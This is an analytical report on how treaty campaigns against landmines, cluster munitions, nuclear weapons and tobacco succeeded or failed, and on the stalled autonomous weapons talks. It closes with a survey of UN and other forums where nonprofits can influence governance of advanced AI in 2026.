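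Ukraine had at least 927 of the 1,063 cluster munition casualties recorded worldwide in 2025, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). Attacks caused 946 of the worldwide casualties, and unexploded remnants caused the rest. Russia has used cluster munitions in Ukraine since 2022, both old stocks and new models, and Ukraine has used them too.

The United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025). The transfers revived the old argument about failure rates. American law bars exports of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1%, and the Pentagon could promise only a rate of no more than 2.35%, so Biden had to waive the limit. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded that his country had joined a convention that discourages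 the use of these weapons. His statement did roughly what Article 21 requires of a member whose ally uses them, but it did not stop the shipments.

On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty, according to Cluster Munition Monitor (2025). At least 47 countries condemned its decision. No other member had followed by then, but the market outside the treaty seems to be growing. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) reports that Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions for the United States. Five years earlier, Israel had announced that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026).

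### Can a ban restrain states that never joined?

Campaigners have long argued that these treaties can work without the major powers, because a ban makes a weapon shameful even for states that haven't joined. Adam Bower, a political scientist at the University of St Andrews, developed a careful version of this argument in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), a study of the Mine Ban Treaty and the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. He argues that once most states have accepted a rule, it changes what counts as acceptable conduct, and even powerful states outside the treaty have to justify their actions against it. These states depend on members as allies and want other governments to see them as responsible, so they adjust some of their behaviour without accepting any legal duty.

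The American record on mines supports him up to a point. The United States stayed outside the treaty but went decades without using anti-personnel mines, and two presidents brought their policies closer to the treaty's terms. Several other non-members, including China, India and Russia, stopped exporting the mines, at least officially. For more than 20 years, no country voted against the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the treaty.

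But the American export ban began in 1992 and the long pause in use in 1991, years before there was a treaty, so the treaty can only have helped to keep both going. The campaign may deserve credit for the export ban, since two of the ICBL's founders worked with Senator Leahy on it. The American military also had little use for anti-personnel mines in the wars it fought in those years, so its record would have been the same whether the reason was shame or lack of need.

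The war in Ukraine helps to separate the two explanations, because it made both weapons valuable again. Biden had called Trump's landmine policy "reckless" but then supplied mines to Ukraine himself (Arms Control Today, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*). In 2023 Russia became the first country to vote against the annual resolution, according to Landmine Monitor (2024). If shame had been the main reason for restraint by countries outside the treaties, that restraint should have lasted better.

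Shame does seem to affect how governments talk about these weapons. Neither side in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh belonged to the cluster munitions treaty, yet there were denials of cluster munition attacks afterward. Mary Wareham, then at Human Rights Watch, took these denials as a sign that the ban was getting stronger, according to Scoop's *Civilian Casualties Rise, Despite Progress In Eliminating Cluster Bombs*. A government that denies an attack expects consequences for it. But cluster munitions still killed or injured 107 people in Azerbaijan, and Biden openly sent the same kind of weapon to Ukraine.

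Bower's argument holds best where the weapon is of modest use to the outsider, which is also where a ban is easiest to get.

### The nuclear weapons ban

Campaigners also won a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which have enormous military value. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition modeled on the ICBL, worked with governments such as Austria and Mexico to shift attention from deterrence to what a nuclear explosion does to people. Norway, Mexico and Austria each hosted a conference on these effects in 2013 and 2014. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations outside the Conference on Disarmament, which requires consensus. On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. ICAN received the Nobel Peace Prize that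 year, and the treaty entered into force in January 2021.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the talks on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and none has signed it. The United States, Britain and France said on the day it was adopted that they did not intend ever to join. Most countries that rely on American nuclear protection also stayed out of the talks, and the Netherlands took part only under pressure from its parliament.

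Campaigners expected the nuclear-armed states to stay outside the treaty, but argued that a ban would influence them indirectly, through their allies, their voters and the banks that finance weapons companies. They can point to some effects. In January 2018 ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, said it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. In 2020 the United States urged countries that had ratified the treaty to withdraw, which suggests it thought the treaty could matter. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, including those of six nuclear-armed states, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The treaty's members had condemned all nuclear threats that June, and ICAN saw its own influence in the G20's wording, but Russia's threats over Ukraine explain it at least as well.

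The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has had no visible effect on nuclear arsenals. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China had about 270 warheads in 2017 and about 600 in January 2025, and all nine nuclear-armed countries are modernising their forces. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that cannot be credited to the treaty, because it was already true for 72 years before the treaty existed.

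The nuclear ban treaty has also had little to change among its members, because almost all of the more than 70 countries that joined had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Mine Ban Treaty led its members to destroy 55 million mines, but the nuclear ban has not yet led to the dismantling of a single warhead. It will do so only if its effect on opinion eventually sways a government that has nuclear weapons.

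### Did the tobacco treaty reduce smoking?

China, India, Russia and the European Union have all joined the tobacco treaty, the FCTC, and the United States is the only major power that has not ratified it. American smoking fell anyway, from about 21% of adults in 2005 to about 12% in 2022, which raises the question of whether joining made a difference.

In a 2019 *BMJ* study, Steven Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that the tobacco treaty had reduced cigarette consumption. They collected annual consumption per adult from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries, which together smoke more than 95% of the world's cigarettes, and used two methods to estimate what would have happened without the treaty. The first, an interrupted time series analysis, fitted a trend to the years before governments adopted the treaty in 2003 and checked whether the level or slope changed afterwards. The second used the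 earlier data to forecast each country's consumption and compared the forecast with actual consumption.

Global consumption per adult was already falling before 2003, and neither method showed that it fell significantly faster afterwards. The result was the same when the researchers measured from the start of the talks or from the date the treaty became binding in each country. Compared with the forecasts, however, annual consumption fell by more than 1,000 cigarettes per adult in rich and European countries and rose by more than 500 in poorer and Asian ones.

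Shannon Gravely and colleagues had found a more encouraging result in *The Lancet Public Health* in 2017. They counted how many of five treaty measures each of 126 countries had adopted in full between 2007 and 2014: high taxes, smoke-free public places, strong health warnings, advertising bans and help with quitting. Average smoking rates in these countries fell from 24.7% in 2005 to 22.2% in 2015. Each extra measure was associated with a further fall of 1.57 percentage points, or 0.94 after the researchers adjusted for region, income and treaty membership.

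The two studies measure the effects of different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Gravely and colleagues ask whether smoking falls more in countries that adopt the treaty's measures, while Hoffman and colleagues ask whether it fell faster once the treaty existed, whatever governments then did about it. Both can be right if the measures work but the treaty did not get enough governments to adopt them soon enough. China, where a state monopoly makes the cigarettes, smokes about 40% of the world's total, so its slow progress strongly affects any global average.

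Each design also has a weakness. Hoffman and colleagues had no proper comparison group, since almost every country joined, so they had to assume that the old trend would have continued without the treaty. If companies moving into poorer countries would otherwise have pushed smoking up there, the treaty could have slowed the rise without the study detecting it. Gravely and colleagues cannot rule out that governments adopt strict measures where the public is already turning against smoking. In *Nature Medicine* in 2024, Guillermo Paraje and colleagues partly solved the comparison problem by using differences in when countries ratified. They found less smoking among young adults and more quitting among older ones after ratification.

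Neither of the earlier studies shows whether the treaty caused governments to adopt the measures. *Impact of the WHO FCTC on tobacco control* (Craig, Fong and colleagues, 2019) reports an expert group's interviews with 350 officials, campaigners, researchers and others in 12 member countries. The interviewers asked whether each law would have passed as quickly and in as strong a form without the treaty. Iran had failed three times to pass a comprehensive law before it ratified the treaty in 2005, and passed one the next year. Everyone interviewed in Madagascar said the country's picture warnings and smoke-free rules would not exist without the treaty. Britain had begun work on smoke-free laws before ratification, but officials used the treaty's guidelines to defend plain packaging when four tobacco companies sued.

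Many of these witnesses had worked on the laws in question, and the countries had agreed to take part, so the sample probably overrepresents successes. Even in these countries, industry resistance delayed or weakened the results. Pakistan decided in 2015 to enlarge its health warnings from 40% to 85% of the pack, but the industry sued, and the country instead moved to 50% in 2018 and 60% in 2019.

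In 2022 Hoffman and another group of colleagues looked beyond tobacco, reviewing 224 studies of treaties' effects for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They concluded that most treaties had failed to achieve their aims, except those on trade and finance. The treaties that did work did so mainly through social pressure and changing norms, which fits Bower's account. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed likely to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. The tobacco treaty and the bans on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons all lack penalties for members that break them.

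## Which tactics moved outcomes across the four cases?

Campaigners against landmines, cluster munitions and tobacco each got a treaty within about five years. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have used most of the same tactics for thirteen years without getting one. Tactics that all four campaigns used may have been necessary, but they cannot explain why only three succeeded.

In the table, the evidence for a tactic is strong if a government changed its position or a draft text changed after campaigners used it, and other explanations fit poorly. It is moderate if the timing fits but other causes also contributed, and weak if nobody has traced a decision to the tactic.

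| Tactic | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Tobacco | Autonomous weapons | Evidence that it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum change | Yes | Yes | Not needed | No | Strong |
| Core group of governments | Yes, led by Canada | Yes, led by Norway | Partly, because the WHO led | Yes, but inside the CCW | Strong, but hard to separate from forum change |
| Drafting and technical evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong for a treaty's wording, moderate for its existence |
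| Shifting the burden of proof | Partly | Yes | No | No | Strong, but from one case |
| Survivors' testimony | Yes | Yes | Not prominent | Little, with few known victims | Moderate |
| Public shaming and praise | Yes | Yes | Yes, daily | Yes, mainly through lists of states' positions | Moderate for undecided governments, weak for major powers |
| Mass mobilisation | Yes | Some | Some | Yes, mostly online | Weak |
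| Monitoring after adoption | Yes | Yes | Partly | No treaty to monitor | Moderate for compliance, irrelevant to adoption |

Four campaigns are too few to separate the effects of eight tactics, especially since campaigners tend to use them together. Rosert and Sauer warn that their comparison of weapons campaigns cannot rank the parts of a strategy or show which combinations are enough to succeed. The grades above are therefore based mostly on what happened within each campaign.

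### Evidence, drafting and the burden of proof

The best evidence that changing forums affected outcomes comes from negotiations on the same weapon under different decision rules and by different groups of states. In May 1996 the CCW restricted landmines, and sixteen months later a conference that could decide by vote banned them. In May 2008 the Oslo Process adopted a treaty on cluster munitions, while the CCW ended the year without a text.

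Technical evidence seems to have mattered most once states were already drafting. Human Rights Watch first called for a moratorium on cluster munitions in December 1999, according to The Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions*, and field research by several NGOs and the ICRC followed. But the CCW's only new agreement in those years was its 2003 protocol on unexploded munitions, which left cluster munitions legal. The M85 study had a much quicker effect in 2007 because the Oslo Process's draft treaty had a blank paragraph for exceptions, and the study was directly relevant to what could go there.

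That blank paragraph also put the burden of proof on governments that wanted to keep a weapon. The GGE's text on autonomous weapons puts the burden on those who want a weapon banned. Its prohibitions mainly cover weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, so a weapon stays legal until someone shows that it cannot comply. Rosert and Sauer's proposal to legally require meaningful human control would partly reverse this, because a government would have to show that its weapons met the requirement.

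NGOs' claims about their drafting work need checking against the treaty text. Human Rights Watch's *111 nations agree landmark ban cluster bombs* (2008) says the organisation defeated attempts to weaken the cluster munitions treaty and "successfully countered" American pressure on allies. The campaign did keep the exceptions narrow, but Article 21, which lets members fight alongside states that use the weapon, is largely what those allies had asked for.

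Survivors' testimony made landmines and cluster munitions much harder to defend in public, but states agreed to ban blinding lasers without it.

### Why a survey found no effect of public pressure

Histories of the weapon bans give public pressure much of the credit. But Tallberg and colleagues found that NGOs that often mobilised the public at the UN rated their own influence no higher than similar NGOs that rarely did. The two findings conflict less than they seem, mainly because they concern different decision-makers.

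The survey measured everyday lobbying of unelected diplomats and officials, whereas the treaty campaigns pressured ministers, who face elections. Britain's prime minister decided to give up the country's cluster munitions six days after his government lost a by-election, while his diplomats in Dublin were still defending one of the weapons.

Much of what the histories call public pressure consisted of giving officials specific information at a useful moment, rather than drawing crowds. Examples include the retired generals' letter to *The Times*, the breakfast with three cabinet ministers and the comparison of Britain's promises with its conduct in the talks. The Dirty Ashtray Award worked partly because delegates read it over their first coffee of the day. These tactics resemble the survey's measures of information and access, which were associated with greater influence. There is much less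 evidence that mass protest had influence. In the best-documented case, a line of protesters outside the tobacco talks apparently silenced the American delegation for one debate without changing the treaty.

The survey could also miss effects that depend on a combination of tactics. Tallberg and colleagues note that most lobby groups work both in private and in public, since visible support gives them more leverage in meetings. If public campaigning mainly makes private access more effective, a model that estimates the two effects separately may show little effect from campaigning. The researchers tested whether information had more effect when an NGO had better access, and found that it did not. They do not report the same test for public campaigning.

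Other differences between the survey and the case studies are reasons to trust the survey more. Case studies concentrate on famous campaigns, but about 54% of the NGOs in the survey's UN sample said they often mobilised the public, and most of those will never win a treaty. Historians may be crediting public campaigns with results that came from less visible work.

The campaign against autonomous weapons fits the survey's pattern quite well. It had experts and regular access to the public talks, and it changed the words diplomats use. Rosert and Sauer also cite polls in which growing majorities in many countries opposed these weapons. But the campaign had little leverage over the Russian and US governments, which could block a mandate. Public pressure seems to work best on an elected government that is undecided and must choose by a known date.

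### What the autonomous weapons campaign lacked

By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations on autonomous weapons, more than supported the landmine or cluster munitions campaigns at the points when Canada and Norway stepped in. About 50 governments publicly supported a landmine ban when Canada issued its invitation in 1996. Rosert and Sauer count only 25 states behind the 2006 declaration on cluster munitions, shortly before Norway announced its own conference.

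In 2020 Rosert and Sauer thought the campaign was not ready to leave the CCW, partly because only 30 parties supported a ban. They cited a theory that a new norm spreads quickly once about a third of all states, including influential ones, have accepted it. More than 65 of the UN's 193 members, or over a third, now support a ban, but some influential states still do not.

They were also concerned that there was no "champion state", and this has only partly changed. In October 2026, seven governments proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Four of them (Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand) had belonged to the core group on cluster munitions. The committee chair, who proposed moving the deadline to 2028, is from Peru, which also belonged to that core group (Løvold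 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

The campaign therefore had much of the old core group and a deadline about as short as Canada's. But the seven governments proposed their deadline in a body where any party could block it. No government has followed Canada and Norway in setting a date, offering a venue and going ahead with whoever came.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons may also have waited too long to ask for talks outside the CCW. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* notes that the landmine and cluster munitions campaigns each left the CCW after one failed review conference. The autonomous weapons campaign has been through three, in 2016, 2021 and 2026. The article attributes part of the earlier delay to the pandemic, which disrupted the talks, but the pandemic doesn't explain the delay in recent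 years.

### Did the sponsors do the real work?

If a treaty needs the support of a state like Canada or Norway, governments may deserve most of the credit that NGOs receive. Matthew Bolton, a political scientist, and Thomas Nash wrote a 2010 article in *Global Policy* on coalitions of NGOs and middle powers, meaning states with diplomatic weight but no great military power. Rosert and Sauer draw on the article for the idea that such partners divide the work and trade resources to make up for what each lacks.

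In the cluster munitions campaign, Norway and NGOs divided the work. Norway could call a conference and pay for research, which no NGO could do by itself. NGOs could publicly embarrass Norway's allies, collect evidence in Lebanon and lobby parliaments in many countries at once, which would have been awkward for a NATO member. Nash helped run the partnership he describes, as coordinator of the Cluster Munition Coalition, but the division of labour matches Borrie's history. An article on the website E-IR adds that Oslo Process members already had good relations with one another, which made their alliance more stable than coalitions that form around a single issue.

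Government sponsorship and NGO influence are therefore largely compatible explanations. Without a government willing to host a treaty conference, the autonomous weapons campaign got its issue onto the agenda and influenced the text, but got no further. No sponsor in the four cases overcame determined opposition without NGOs.

Low stakes are a more serious rival explanation, and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers is the best evidence for it. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue in 1986, and the ICRC took it up in 1989. By 1991 the ICRC had held four expert meetings on the technical, medical, psychological and legal questions, rather than mobilising the public. The United States moved from opposing a ban to leading support for one. States then settled their last differences in a closed meeting, where the American preference for a narrow ban prevailed. They agreed the ban by consensus in the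 CCW, with a weaker campaign than the one against autonomous weapons.

A treaty does not always require a vote or much public pressure. Good evidence and patient diplomacy may be enough when the states that could block it have little to lose. A treaty can also succeed when the stakes are high. The tobacco industry was rich and fought hard, but most governments expected to gain from less smoking, and the WHO could adopt the treaty by a two-thirds vote.

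Support from UN officials explains only part of the tobacco outcome, because similar support has not produced a mandate to negotiate on autonomous weapons. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, put these weapons on his disarmament agenda in 2018. In September 2026 UN officials joined ministers in calling for negotiations, according to Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). On tobacco, the WHO also had the legal power to adopt a convention, a majority of members who wanted one, and a leader who organised the talks.

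Shocking events mostly seem to affect timing. The 2006 war in Lebanon came a few months before Norway's announcement and provided the evidence for the M85 study. The use of cluster munitions in Afghanistan and Iraq had also caused public concern, but those wars led only to a coalition and more talks. The war in Lebanon, by contrast, coincided with a failed CCW conference and a government ready to act. No comparable event prompted the tobacco and laser treaties.

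### One objection against 98 supporters

The CCW has 128 parties. If all of them vote, a two-thirds majority takes 86 votes, so 43 opponents can block a decision, compared with one under consensus. The table shows the outcome of a few possible votes under each rule.

| For | Against | Not voting | Consensus | Two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | 1 | 0 | Blocked | Passes |
| 98 | 30 | 0 | Blocked | Passes |
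| 86 | 42 | 0 | Blocked | Passes |
| 85 | 43 | 0 | Blocked | Fails |
| 70 | 35 | 23 | Blocked | Passes |

The count of 98 is uncertain. Stop Killer Robots published it halfway through the November conference, and it includes states that were only open to a binding protocol. Some of the 98 may not be CCW parties. In September, 70 of the 76 states that supported negotiations were parties. At the same proportion, about 90 of the 98 would be parties, only four more than the 86 needed if every party voted. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Guardian put the number of states pushing for new law at more than 100, so the total also depends on what counts as support.

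But treaty conferences usually count only states that are present and voting, so abstentions and absences don't count as votes against, and the threshold is easier to reach. The 70 parties that backed negotiations in September could carry a decision as long as no more than 35 others voted no. Some states that would be happy to let Russia's objection block a treaty might also abstain instead of voting against it in public.

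Supporters may not need to hold a vote. Conferences adopted the cluster munitions treaty by consensus and the tobacco treaty unanimously, although the rules allowed a vote on both. Opponents who know they can be outvoted have a reason to bargain for a clause they can accept, as Britain did in Dublin. In the CCW, where decisions require consensus, Russia could hold out until the word "negotiate" was removed.

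Rosert and Sauer would rather change the CCW's voting practice than leave the CCW. They point out that consensus is a tradition in Geneva and that the convention does not strictly require it, so the parties could in theory decide by majority. This would keep the talks where most states want them. The change looks difficult after November 2026, when Russia held up the conference's agenda over a dispute about observers. A majority that insisted on a vote could also provoke a walkout, and the result would then look much like a treaty negotiated elsewhere.

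Small states sometimes benefit from consensus too. In November 2011, the CCW considered a protocol that would have regulated cluster munitions but allowed many types that the 2008 treaty bans. Small and medium-sized states rejected it against the wishes of larger powers, a result that Nash (2011) celebrated in *We are all Costa Ricans today*. A two-thirds rule might have given the major military powers a weaker treaty of their own to cite.

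### What a vote costs

Campaigners who move negotiations out of a body that decides by consensus usually get a stronger treaty, but fewer of the states that matter most join it, because a state that loses a vote can still refuse. The table shows this pattern in the four cases and some related negotiations. Its third column is a rough judgement of what the most resistant governments stood to lose.

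| Negotiation | Decision rule | Stakes for opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Consensus | Low | Narrow ban with American support |
| Landmines in the CCW, 1996 | Consensus | Moderate | Restrictions that bind the United States |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Vote possible | Moderate | Total ban, with the United States, Russia, China and India outside |
| Tobacco, 2003 | Vote possible | High for companies, lower for most governments | Nearly universal membership, but many soft duties |
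| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Vote possible | Moderate | Ban with a narrow exception, with the United States and Russia outside |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | Vote possible | Very high | Total ban, with all nine nuclear-armed states outside |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | Consensus | High | No mandate for a binding treaty |

The decision rule did most to determine whether a treaty's text was strong, and how much states had at stake did most to determine who joined. The number of supporters can therefore be a misleading guide to a treaty's effect. The nuclear ban won 122 votes, about as many states as signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa and more than the 107 that adopted the cluster munitions treaty in Dublin, but it has not removed any warheads. Campaigners choosing a forum need to ask whether the treaty would still do some good without the states that now block it.

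The landmine treaty was clearly useful even with some countries outside it, because its members had mines to destroy and land to clear. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons would be giving up weapons that rivals outside the treaty kept. That would be a much greater sacrifice than joining the landmine treaty was for a country whose army had stopped relying on mines.

Defenders of small treaties expect them to influence states that haven't joined. Corsi, writing in the *Harvard Human Rights Journal* soon after states adopted the cluster munitions treaty, saw promising signs that its norms were taking hold despite opposition from powerful users. The wars since 2022 have made that look optimistic. The Broker's *Bottom up arms control* argues that coalitions of willing states can strengthen global governance from below, as Canada and Norway did when they negotiated a landmine treaty outside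 the UN and then brought the finished text back to it. The landmine treaty's membership grew well beyond the original group, but the main holdouts did not join.

Opponents have also learned from the landmine ban. *Changing history*, a study of contemporary arms control, finds that sceptical military powers used their political, economic and institutional resources to weaken later agreements. Those with the technology sometimes worked around the new rules instead. American conduct in 2008 fits this account, since the United States shaped the cluster munitions treaty by lobbying over joint military operations, without attending the conference. A campaign that moves negotiations to a new forum today should expect major powers to put pressure on its sponsors from the start. Canada largely avoided such pressure in 1996 because its move took everyone by surprise.

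Campaigners have mostly chosen strong treaties over ones that more states would join. Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide that draws on several campaigns, suggests new messages, partners and targets for harder times but recommends preserving the movement's basic principles. Choosing a strong treaty makes sense if a clear rule can gain members over time. But a strong treaty can also lose members when they feel threatened by a neighbour that never joined, as the departures from the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026 show.

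## Where can nonprofits enter UN decisions on advanced AI today?

No UN body is negotiating a treaty on advanced AI, so nonprofits have no draft or vote to influence. They can work with two new UN bodies, a scientific panel and an annual conference. Outsiders can take part in both without ECOSOC status and can chair sessions at the conference, but governments have given neither body the power to negotiate.

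### The Scientific Panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), or resolution 79/325, established both bodies. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025. It covers only non-military AI, so a nonprofit worried about AI in targeting or nuclear command has to go elsewhere, for example to the CCW.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Panel publishes a summary report each year, and shorter briefs if it sees a need. The summary report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which is almost the same rule the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change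 follows. Experts can therefore tell governments how serious a risk is and what different measures might do about it, but not which measure to choose.

The resolution has no provision for organisations to join the Panel or observe its meetings, but nonprofit researchers can apply for seats, and the Panel may consult outside experts informally. Both co-chairs, interviewed in UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), have ties to nonprofits. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, went to the UN in September 2025 to announce a campaign for international limits on AI. Campaigners can probably get a hearing from the co-chairs, but the Panel's report may not prescribe policy, so neither co-chair can use it to argue for a campaign's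 demands.

The Panel presented a preliminary report on 6 July 2026. According to IISD, a sustainable development think tank, the Panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Nonprofits can use the report much as landmine campaigners used the ICRC's military study, because a government will find it awkward to dismiss experts the Assembly appointed.

### The Global Dialogue

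The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. The resolution opens it to governments and "all relevant stakeholders" and does not mention consultative status. The first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 people. They included delegations from 163 countries and representatives of more than 1,000 other organisations, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, an article by CADE, a project that helps civil society groups take part in digital policy. Those organisations included companies, universities and international bodies.

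At least 30 of the 193 UN members sent no delegation to the session, although Brookings, a Washington think tank, wrote that all of them sat at the same table. Still, Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the countries there had never before taken part in a discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks on Global AI Safety Framework* (2026).

Nonprofits could influence the session beforehand. Consultations began in January 2026, according to IT-Online. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, invited governments and outside organisations to apply to co-chair the thematic discussions, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. Organisations had to put forward a senior representative by late May, according to the UN's call for applications.

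One such role went to Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large AI companies. In the CCW, only diplomats chair meetings. Finlay (2026) argues in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that governments already have the roadmap they need to deal with AI's risks.

The openness has limits. Giving each of the 1,000 outside organisations three minutes to speak would have taken 50 hours, so most can have done little more than listen. The session's main product was a non-binding summary by the two co-chairs, who saw four areas of "emerging convergence". The first two were that AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's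 list of recurring themes adds human rights and the protection of children. These topics are much closer to the agendas of rights and development groups than to those of groups that fear people will lose control of AI.

NGOs tried to influence the summary before it came out. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* set out the points its contributors thought the co-chairs should recognise, listed gaps in the discussion and recommended changes for the next session. The initiative brings together companies and human rights groups, so it already had practice writing text that both could accept.

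Nonprofits' best opportunity to affect a decision probably comes in 2027. The Dialogue's second session is in New York that May, and the resolution requires the session's co-chairs to hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. Only governments will take part in the agreement, but the co-chairs must take other contributions into account. The result will feed into the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states first promised to create the Panel and the Dialogue. The review will take place during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when the Assembly may also decide whether either body continues.

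Common understandings are not a treaty or a mandate to negotiate one, but the Assembly can open treaty talks by majority vote, as it did on cybercrime. A nonprofit that wants governments to consider treaty talks on AI could start by getting a helpful phrase into the common understandings. To do that, it would need to find a government willing to propose the phrase by the spring.

### The Secretary-General's call

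In 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the UN General Assembly's annual high-level week, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At its close, Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He wants states to develop it within a year and put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Countries that cannot do this alone would get support.

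Guterres did not ask for a treaty on advanced AI. The next day he told the Security Council that states should urgently negotiate a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but on advanced AI he spoke only of a framework, common baselines and common methods of evaluation (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The word "framework", like "instrument" in the CCW's November decision, leaves open whether the result will be binding. Only states can start the talks, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the proposal's progress will depend on governments and on how much effort his successor puts into it.

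Nonprofits attended the summit, which drew more than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society, according to Tan (2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report. But the summit's Call to Action mostly urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep the most capable AI models (frontier models) under human control.

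The United States and China had set out their positions two months earlier, when the Security Council discussed AI on 23 September. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). President Trump had said the day before that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology. China called for shared global governance (The News International, 2026, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*). The Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States can veto them.

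The US and China do discuss AI with each other. Before President Xi's visit to Washington that week, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that affect national security. NGOs have no formal way into bilateral talks like these and can influence them only through the two governments at home.

Other governments were more supportive of international rules. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the country would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards. Mottley wants small states to have more say in the rules. She also thinks governments should be able to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and should make this a condition of buying them.

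### Forums outside the UN

Governments have discussed advanced AI at a series of summits since November 2023, when the United States and China both signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. The next summit was in New Delhi in February 2026. The host government chooses the guests, so a nonprofit's access depends on how well it knows the officials organising the event, and it has to build new relationships when the summit moves to another country.

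On 22 September 2026, the leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the European Commission, published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the signatories want mandatory testing before a model's release and assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The first signatory was Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the cluster munitions process as foreign minister in 2006. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

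President Macron then hosted a meeting of about 50 participants in Paris on 9 November, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counts six countries and ten companies. Two weeks later, Macron put the totals at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when the declaration came out, although Bessent took part in the discussion.

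The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results and share information about serious incidents. Developers committed to disclosing known risks and having a way to shut down models within their control. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of discretion. The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a nonprofit, called it weak.

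The text nevertheless gives nonprofits some openings. Independent evaluators will need people who can test models, and some organisations that do this are nonprofits. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, open to employees and "other relevant stakeholders", which could include an NGO that learns of a danger.

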